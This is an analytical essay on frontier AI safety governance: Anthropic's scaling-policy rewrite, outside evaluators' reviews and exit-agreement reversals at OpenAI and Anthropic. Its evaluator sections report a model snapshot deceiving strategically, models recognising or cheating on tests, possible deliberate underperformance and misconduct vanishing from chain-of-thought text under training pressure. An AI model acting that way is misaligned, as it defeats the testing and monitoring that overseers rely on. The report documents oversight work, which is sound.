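ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its models' weights from theft. Karnofsky thinks the policy led to a concerted security effort and that the company was right to expand its capacity for this work, but he is less sure about what it chose to emphasise. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Weights are very large files, so a low limit gives staff time to notice a theft. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need almost 28 hours at ten megabytes per second.

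Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet. But he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably would have met even without the limits on data.

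On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic settled part of this disagreement by changing a footnote. The list of attackers it had to stop had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. This explanation is coherent, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it had to meet it. The security work is therefore weaker evidence that the policy made the company do difficult things than the jailbreak work is.

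### Why Karnofsky wanted to drop the pause

The first policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Karnofsky began pushing to change this in February 2025, a month after he joined the staff full-time, and the change took him a year.

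Karnofsky's main complaint was that Anthropic could not meet the requirements for the next levels. The policy described them only vaguely, but people generally took them to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND had written that no one could yet achieve its highest level of security. Staff lost the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work, because they could only try measures that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope for more time.

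He also thought the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would force the company to slow down or stop, at great cost. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

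Anthropic's statements partly support this worry. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". But it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Publishing the report was a sensible response to the uncertainty, and reduces the suspicion that Anthropic chose its answer to save itself trouble.

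In public, the company put more stress on its rivals. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the rewritten policy, Anthropic argued more fully that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

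Karnofsky acknowledges that people at the company give different reasons for the change, and his main one is the design flaws. The two explanations are hard to separate because competition probably underlies both. Anthropic might have met the security requirements given several more years, but it was unwilling to fall behind.

The advocates were partly responsible for the unreachable requirements. In 2023 Karnofsky already thought that stopping state-backed thieves would be unachievable if very powerful AI came soon. He still helped METR propose commitments of this kind because he assumed that companies knew what they could achieve and would object to the rest. He also expected them to revise the policies easily. The LessWrong commenter recalled telling Anthropic employees that such security was unrealistic and being told to defer to the company's security chief. If both recollections are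 accurate, the advocates expected Anthropic to correct their proposal, but its employees trusted the company's own experts to make it work.

### What replaced the pause

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. It kept its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security against state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

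It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic can change the goals, though it promises to try not to weaken one just because it has failed to reach it. On 2 April, 37 days after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met two of them. One was to launch some unusually ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. The other was to finish an internal report on data retention.

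Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on internal models that pose significant additional risks. The company must estimate the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If its case rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest than judgements under the old policy, because admitting that a risk is high no longer obliges the company to stop.

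Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires outside experts to review a report only if the model is "highly capable" and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers cannot own a stake in the company or have close personal ties to anyone there, a rule that would have excluded Karnofsky in 2023. He defends the late deadline by arguing that suitable reviewers are scarce. Many Anthropic employees know people in the AI safety field and may donate to its non-profits, so a reviewer could depend on their money. He wrote that Anthropic was already arranging a review of its first report, although it was not required to.

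Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Both situations will be hard to recognise because, as Karnofsky concedes, companies know little about one another's safeguards or unreleased models. He describes these promises as signals of intent and does not expect them to solve the problem of competition.

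Nearly everything depends on when a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic uses its threshold for automated AI research to decide this. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. The policy gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a year:

Normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

Doubled rate of progress: 9 × 9 = 81 times

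In April, Anthropic compared the rate of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. By July, it had decided that the threshold should not apply if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but the overall pace was constant or slowing, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is a fair point about the danger of a sudden jump, but a model could now do a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering either the required review or the promises to delay.

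### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The LessWrong commenter thought it had. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold the company to the thresholds. He reproduced an exchange in which Hubinger had defended the policy in these terms. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He argued that it did make this clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate question.

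The commenter compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then uses its right to amend the privacy policy and shares them. The comparison fits what employees said in conversation, but it fits the document less well, because there Anthropic openly reserved the right to make changes. Karnofsky accepts part of the blame, writing that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

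He also writes that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise its key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That overstates what the first version said. It made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", so for the first 13 months competition alone didn't excuse Anthropic from pausing. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. The new version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act. METR's original description had included a wide exception of this kind.

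Another critic accepted Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff but argued that if the consequences of a pause tempted Anthropic to misjudge its models, the company could not be trusted to govern itself. In the critic's view, removing the pause only left Anthropic free to release dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that feeling pressure is not a failure of governance, and compared it to the pressure people often feel not to admit a mistake. He also denied that a stricter promise is always less reckless. His answer is weakest for the most dangerous models, because an honest report that a model is very risky protects nobody unless someone acts on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether to act.

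Another objection came from the logic of deterrence. A country promises to retaliate against a nuclear attack in order to prevent one, even though retaliating afterwards would do no good. Similarly, a firm promise to pause might have discouraged a race between the labs, so it could be worth making even if pausing in the middle of a race looks pointless. However, Karnofsky writes elsewhere in his post that he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by a single lab as an opportunity. A promise to pause would hardly have restrained them. Deterrence also requires that others believe the promise, and Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause.

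They disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came, or dropped the promise openly. They preferred that it drop the promise openly, because planning to use the escape clause would have given the company a reason to keep arguing that it was adding little to the danger. But they also argued that if, as Anthropic reasoned, only regulation can solve the problem of competition, the company should campaign for regulation harder than it does. Several commenters agreed, and one wanted Anthropic's chief executive to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable.

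The dispute then turned to the advocates' strategy. The LessWrong commenter argued that people worried about AI had spent years developing tests and conditional promises when they should have been asking governments to slow AI down. Karnofsky replied that the political record was even more discouraging for those who had wanted an immediate pause. Hubinger conceded that the policies had depended on becoming law, which he now thought extremely unlikely. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, answered that its main purpose had always been to find out how dangerous AI systems are and tell the world, which remains useful whether or not companies keep their promises. She acknowledged that she may have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past.

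### What survived

Anthropic had been loosening its policy long before it dropped the commitment to pause. In October 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and disclosed several small lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It fixed some of these problems by improving its procedures and others by relaxing the rules.

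| Part of the 2023 policy | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped it in February 2026, apart from delays in two situations |
| Test at least every three months | Extended the interval to six months in October 2024 |
| Aim for tests that trigger well before the danger, with a sixfold margin | Dropped the figure in October 2024 because testing methods could not support it |
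| Treat early signs of self-replication as a trigger for ASL-3 | Made them a prompt for further tests in October 2024 |
| Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Dropped the commitment in March 2025 |
| Protect against misuse for biological weapons | Activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and kept it in the rewrite |
| Put a staff member in charge of compliance | Kept the post and expanded its duties |

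The self-replication rule was the clearest sign of METR's influence on the first policy, but it lasted only 13 months as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the abilities specified in the rule were not dangerous enough to need those safeguards. Anthropic still uses the general framework that METR promoted, linking named dangers to tests and protections and publishing its reasons.

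Later changes have both strengthened and weakened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic allowed the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it replaced its promise to show unredacted Risk Reports to all regular staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees. The earlier rewrite had also removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category, and none of the updates up to 8 July mention a new threshold for them. Later that month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, so it could have responded to a danger of that sort, but none of its listed thresholds was specific to cyber operations.

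Google DeepMind's first framework was less binding than Anthropic's, so the company had less to withdraw, while OpenAI's was closer to Anthropic's. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive shared Anthropic's worry that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing anything like the new reports. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises the same concern and the question of why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

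California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework and follow it. One commenter noted that the European Union's code of practice goes further, since companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they have determined the risks are acceptable. Karnofsky counts the spread of such rules as a partial success, but does not think governments are close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious safeguards. A law that mainly requires a company to follow its own framework also gives the company a reason to write one that is easy to follow.

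## Outside testing before release

A lab that writes its own scaling policy usually also judges whether its models have reached the danger levels the policy sets. External evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a lab's models or review its claims about risk, can check that judgement. They include METR, which also developed the idea of scaling policies, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. Outside testing makes a difference only if the lab gives testers access and acts on what they find. Labs have repeatedly given METR access since 2023, but it is harder to show that findings from METR or any other evaluator changed what a lab released.

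### How an engagement runs

The details vary, but METR's work with Anthropic has gone roughly like this:

1. The two sides sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the company grants access. METR may get the model itself, or an unredacted company report and the chance to question its authors.
2. METR tests the model or examines the evidence in whatever time it has.
3. It asks the company to fill gaps. In 2025 it gave Anthropic a list of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.
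4. It sends the company a draft. The company can correct mistakes, supply more information or change its own claims.
5. The company reads the final text before publication, mainly to remove confidential information.

Outside testers often have little time with a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testers sometimes got days instead of weeks. Many had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and reached its usage limits before finishing a large evaluation.

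Failing to find a danger is reassuring only if the testers had a fair chance of finding it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and testers never raise a false alarm. If they would find the ability 90% of the time given several weeks, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If they would find it only half the time given a few days, a clean result lowers the probability to about 5%.

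Giving testers more time would not solve every problem with testing. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them. Testers then have to work out how a model would behave if it did not recognise the test.

### GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023

ARC Evals, as METR was then called, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before the companies released them. Beth Barnes, who led the team, had worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, according to METR's page *Beth Barnes*. Christiano, who ran ARC, had also worked at OpenAI, alongside Anthropic's founders, so the testers already knew people at the labs.

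ARC Evals mainly tested for self-replication, including whether a model could earn the money to keep running if nobody tried to stop it. Barnes discussed this work in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, and her interviewer noted that she had been doing it since at least the previous summer. She did not say whether ARC Evals first offered its tests to the labs or the labs first asked for them.

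OpenAI disclosed in its paper on GPT-4 that the testers had used several early versions but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The testers also could not fine-tune the model, a serious limitation because fine-tuning can get a model to do tasks that it would otherwise refuse or wrongly claim it cannot do. Barnes and her colleagues tried to allow for the mistakes they thought fine-tuning would have fixed, but this was partly guesswork.

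The 2023 tests were also unlikely to stop either release, because nobody had settled which results should do so. They are best understood as practice for testing more dangerous models. When the interviewer asked Barnes how she would decide to tell a lab that it could not release a model, she said her team was still working that out. She thought evaluators needed to check closely once models became significantly more capable than GPT-4. She believed the models of the time could already do many of the basic steps of copying themselves, but were poor at adapting what they knew to the situation.

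The episode is fairly good evidence that advocates can win access. ARC Evals was in touch with both labs before the releases, and the labs took its tests seriously enough to give it access to unreleased models. Government pressure is a poor alternative explanation, since the labs made their promises about testing to the White House only that July. Publicity is a better one, because an outside test makes a company look careful even if the testers cannot stop a release. If ARC Evals had not existed, OpenAI and Anthropic might have invited another group, but they would have had trouble finding one with self-replication tests ready to use. The advocates therefore probably influenced what outsiders tested for more than whether the labs let any in.

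METR's access to the labs also continued. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, and METR (2026) reports that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Barnes had argued in an interview that using a model inside a lab could be almost as risky as releasing it publicly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of that risk in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to place evaluators inside their companies.

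Testers with access to a model may still lack information they need. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that the hidden chain of thought in OpenAI's newer models, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, was a problem. Without it, testers find it harder to tell whether a model that does badly is unable to do the task or is deliberately underperforming. A year after GPT-4's release, Henshall (2024) wrote in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that the tests governments and companies were relying on were themselves far from ready.

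### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved partway through development. Apollo found that the snapshot used deception strategically more often than any other frontier model it had studied. It concluded, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally," though it did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic printed this advice in the model's system card, the testing report published with the release, and Fortune (2025) reported it within days.

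Anthropic released a later version of the model than the one Apollo tested, so this is not a clear case of a lab overruling its safety testers. Anthropic attributed most, but not all, of the behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it had not yet tried to fix when Apollo ran its tests. It also noted that Apollo had used artificial situations, which made it hard to know how often the model would deceive people in normal use. Even so, Anthropic called the increase over an earlier Claude model "highly concerning".

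Apollo's advice clearly came before the release, but it is much less clear that it changed anything, because Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had already seen in the snapshot. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since companies prefer to find serious faults themselves. But the claim is plausible, because the system card describes several related problems that Anthropic's own tests had found. A developer would also normally try to correct a model that obeys harmful instructions too readily, and there is no sign that Anthropic had planned to release the snapshot as it was.

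Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. The value of that depends on how much the two sets of tests overlap. Suppose that Anthropic's staff would catch a given fault with probability 0.9, and that Apollo would independently catch it with probability 0.6. The probability that only Apollo catches it is:

(1 − 0.9) × 0.6 = 0.06

With these invented numbers, Apollo finds most of the faults but tells Anthropic something new only 6% of the time. The figure is lower if both teams tend to miss the same faults. An outside finding can also put pressure on a lab. Once Anthropic had agreed to publish Apollo's verdict, it would have been embarrassing to release the model without being able to describe a fix.

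The weakest part of Anthropic's response is that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on its own tests of similar scenarios, Anthropic believed that the final model behaved about as well in such situations as models it had already released. Asking Apollo to repeat its tests would have been the obvious way to show that the fix had worked. Some critics found it strange to hire a tester, receive a warning like this one and not ask for a second test.

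In August 2025, three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, METR began reviewing the company's case that the model was unlikely to sabotage anything important. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo about the early snapshot and gave it evidence about the deceptive behaviour and the fixes. METR concluded that the risk was low. This makes it more likely that Anthropic had dealt with the deceptive behaviour, but METR relied mostly on evidence from Anthropic.

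### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

That review was the first of three in which METR examined Anthropic's written arguments about risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the exercise as practice for duties that Anthropic's scaling policy might impose later. METR classed its objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical flaw was one serious enough to make METR reject a main conclusion. It rated no objection critical in the three published reviews.

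| Anthropic's report | METR began | METR published | Change in METR's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Significant ones fell from 6 to 3 and minor ones from 17 to 9 |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | Dropped 2 significant and 6 minor ones after Anthropic revised the report |
| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Dropped 1 significant and 1 minor one, expecting Anthropic to revise the report |

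The best evidence of influence comes from the 2025 review and concerns the chain of thought. Anthropic's staff look for misconduct partly by reading what a model writes there. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the signs of misconduct may disappear from the text while the misconduct continues. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

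The sequence of events is unusually clear, and Anthropic read METR's account before publication and made no changes. METR's question prompted the investigation, though Anthropic's own reviewers were examining the same report and might eventually have found the error. The correction may have affected later models. METR had recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and METR welcomed the steps Anthropic had suggested for the future.

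The first review of 2026 led to quicker changes. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report six days later. METR then dropped several complaints from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), including that Anthropic had not explained clearly enough which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR (2026) expected the public version of the report to resemble the revised one.

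METR's main objection, that Claude Opus 4.6 might have recognised it was being tested, remained after the revision. Such recognition would make the model's good behaviour less informative. METR also advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. At 10%, if Anthropic picks what it monitors at random, it has a 90% chance of missing a single bad session. Following this advice would cost much more than rewording a report, so it would be better evidence that METR can change what Anthropic does.

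The third review concerned Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

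In March, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. After seeing more material, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore called Anthropic's statement inaccurate and proposed wording that mentioned the missing answer. METR prepared a second version of its review, assuming Anthropic would make the correction.

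One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the result. A larger flaw was that the survey's most sceptical option was a probability below 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%. The sample was also small. If 18% of relevant staff had disagreed with the company, a random group of 15 would still have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. METR added that privately messaging employees to ask them to explain an answer could push them towards a more reassuring one, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

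METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible sign that it was automating research. Both reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 thus depended partly on evidence that did not exist before the release. If METR had reviewed the same arguments beforehand, it might have told Anthropic that the case for release was inadequate. Because Anthropic waited until after the release, it lost little by accepting criticism, and METR could change only what the company wrote about a model that people were already using.

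METR has also tested some Anthropic models before release. In June 2026, Anthropic cited METR's testing of Claude Mythos 5 as consistent with its own view that the model was well below the company's engineers at AI research. A result like this supports the company's decision and gives no reason to change it. Outside review of the risk reports is also not yet routine. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust had not requested an outside review of the August 2026 report, and thought it should request one next time.

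### Whether the evaluators are independent

Critics object that evaluators rely on the companies they are supposed to judge. A tester who embarrasses a lab may get less time with its next model, or none. METR also uses access and computing credit from the companies for its research and engineering, so losing a lab's goodwill would hurt that work as well as its evaluations.

The personal ties are also close. Karnofsky, a former adviser to METR and the husband of Anthropic's president, co-wrote the Anthropic report that METR reviewed in 2025. Open Philanthropy, which he helped lead, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022, when ARC Evals was still part of ARC. Barnes received equity in OpenAI when she worked there. By her account, she would have sold it sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and did not let her donate it, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding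 pledge to give away 80% of it.

METR replies that donations fund its work, that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and that its assessments disclose any that remain. This addresses the suspicion that labs pay for favourable results, but it does less to address METR's dependence on labs for access, which donors cannot provide. Disclosure also cannot correct a bias that friends share, such as trusting one another's honesty too much.

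METR also has trouble verifying what companies tell it. In 2025 it wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's list of assumptions, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. It interviewed only one employee before publishing. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, but METR could not directly confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

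In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR accepted this because the two sides were still trying out the process, but it hopes that in future companies will only be able to remove confidential information. Across the two reviews, Anthropic's control led METR to make only one change, which was to word a minor objection more vaguely in the first. METR was also free to tell people that a review was under way, so they could have noticed if Anthropic had blocked publication.

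METR's published criticism is reasonable evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR called one of the company's claims inaccurate and its evidence inadequate, and Anthropic let it publish both judgements. But METR agreed with the main conclusion of each of the three reports, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without withdrawing a model. A review that advised withdrawal would strain the arrangement far more.

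## Reversals that followed public or legal pressure

External evaluators have reason to avoid public disputes with labs because they depend on them for access. Some had also promised not to disparage a lab. When Beth Barnes of METR left OpenAI, she signed an agreement never to disparage the company, and it was still in force when her team tested GPT-4. OpenAI released her from it in 2024, soon after a journalist exposed such agreements. In that case and two others, a lab reversed a policy after public pressure from former employees, journalists, forum users or state officials.

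### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests" (becomes theirs) after they have worked there for a set time. OpenAI told departing employees they had to sign a further agreement within 60 days to keep equity that had already vested. By signing, they promised never to criticise OpenAI, and not to tell anyone about the promise. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that listed former staff, OpenAI had asked departing staff for such promises since at least 2017. The threat to their equity dated from 2019.

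A few people resisted privately. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022 to work on governance, quit by 18 April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he refused to sign the agreement. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* puts it at 85% of his family's net worth. Vox found that OpenAI gave at least two departing employees seven days to sign and resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One departing employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him he could not take part in future sales. Because OpenAI is a private company, former employees can usually sell their equity only when it arranges a sale.

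The public part of the dispute took six days:

- **Friday 17 May 2024.** Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described the agreement and named Kokotajlo as someone who had refused it. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. When Kelsey Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."
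- **Saturday 18 May.** Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised, said that he had not known about it, and said that OpenAI was already changing the documents.
- **Wednesday 22 May.** Altman and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Vox published the documents with the executives' signatures. OpenAI told Vox that it would drop the non-disparagement clause and release former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.
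- **Thursday 23 May.** OpenAI sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw, promising that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of them.

The short interval makes it easier to show that the story caused the reversal. Suppose that OpenAI, left alone, had an even chance of dropping the terms in any given year. The probability that it would do so in one particular period of six days is:

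1 − 0.5^(6/365) ≈ 0.011

Assuming the story had a 50% chance of producing a reversal that quickly, the timing is about 44 times as likely if the story influenced the decision as if it didn't. These numbers are invented, but timing is weaker evidence for the effect of private engagement. OpenAI's Charter, for example, came 27 months after Hassabis forwarded an essay to Musk, which left time for many other influences.

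The main alternative explanation is that OpenAI was already fixing the problem. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that "the team did catch this ~month ago", which would be around the time Kokotajlo left. If OpenAI was going to act within a particular 60-day period anyway, the chance of it acting in those six days by coincidence rises to 10%. The timing is then only five times as likely if the story mattered as if it didn't.

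Kwon's account may explain the removal of the threat to equity, but it explains the rest less well. OpenAI's first statement acknowledged no change. Altman's apology dealt with equity and did not release anyone from a promise already made. OpenAI offered that release only after Vox had obtained the signed documents and begun asking about them. If OpenAI had been completing a planned correction, it would more likely have announced it all at once. Publicity therefore very probably caused OpenAI to release former staff, and at least hastened the removal of the threat.

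It is less clear whether Altman learned something new from the story or already knew and acted out of embarrassment. On 10 April 2023 he had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, which included the power to cancel that equity. Gizmodo took this to suggest that he knew, but chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so the signature is not proof. By Kwon's own account, however, some OpenAI staff had known for a month without telling the people affected, so for the company as a whole embarrassment probably mattered more than new information.

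Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by then, so he counts as an outside advocate. His refusal gave Piper a named source who had accepted a large loss, and other former employees gave Vox the documents. Piper, the journalist who found and pursued the story, also counted herself among the people who care deeply that AI goes well. Current employees then questioned the executives too. No court or regulator took part. The advocates probably could not have forced the change without a journalist, since at least one former employee had already objected through a lawyer and received only a different threat.

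At first it was hard to tell how far the release reached. Around 1 June, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. But people had a reason to stay quiet even after being released. One former employee explained that OpenAI had released him from the promise not to criticise it, but not clearly from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he asked for permission before mentioning it. Others received differently worded emails. Barnes was unsure of the legal status of hers, because her original agreement allowed changes only through a document signed by both sides.

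In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn" the public without retaliation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the group still complained about the exit agreements. The release had not met their wider demand, because former staff still had separate duties to keep company information confidential.

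### Anthropic's concealed clauses

Anthropic had used similar clauses without the threat to equity. Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he knew this from private information and knew of no case in which the company had withheld vested equity.

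Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same discussion that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

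McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka objected that the ones he knew of were perfectly clear. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, later published the wording of his own agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. It required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. This supports Habryka, though it does not show that McCandlish knew what every agreement said.

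If McCandlish's date is right, Habryka's post cannot have started the change. Anthropic began removing the clauses nine days after OpenAI's memo to its former staff, so the scandal at OpenAI is a much better explanation. Anthropic may have seen the same fault in its own contracts, or feared similar publicity. But outsiders have only Anthropic's own statement as evidence for the date, and the company announced nothing during June. One commenter asked why it had waited until somebody else drew attention to its agreements.

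Habryka's post more plausibly caused the disclosure and the freedom it gave to people who had already signed. McCandlish was replying directly to Habryka, and new contracts would not have helped former employees who did not know they could now speak. Nanda's experience supports this. He asked Anthropic to release him after the discussion began, and it released him from both the non-disparagement clause and the duty of secrecy.

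Nanda made his request privately, but Anthropic was already under public scrutiny at the time. When he left the company, Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer and he had negotiated other parts of the agreement, but he did not contest this clause, so he had not tested what the company would do without that scrutiny. A critic has since alleged that Anthropic refused an earlier request from an employee to drop the clause. If that is true, the public discussion made the company more willing to grant something it had previously refused.

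Advocates played a larger role here than in OpenAI's case. Habryka published the claim himself on a forum that many Anthropic employees read, and no official or court was involved. But he could do this so easily partly because his readers had already learned from Piper's reporting why such clauses mattered.

### What it cost to give way

Neither company had to delay a model, give up revenue or let a competitor get ahead. OpenAI said that it had never taken anyone's vested equity, so it was giving up a threat rather than money. The threat may also have been legally weak. Barnes wrote that she had received legal advice that her whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Suing a former researcher for a reasonable criticism about safety would also have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation.

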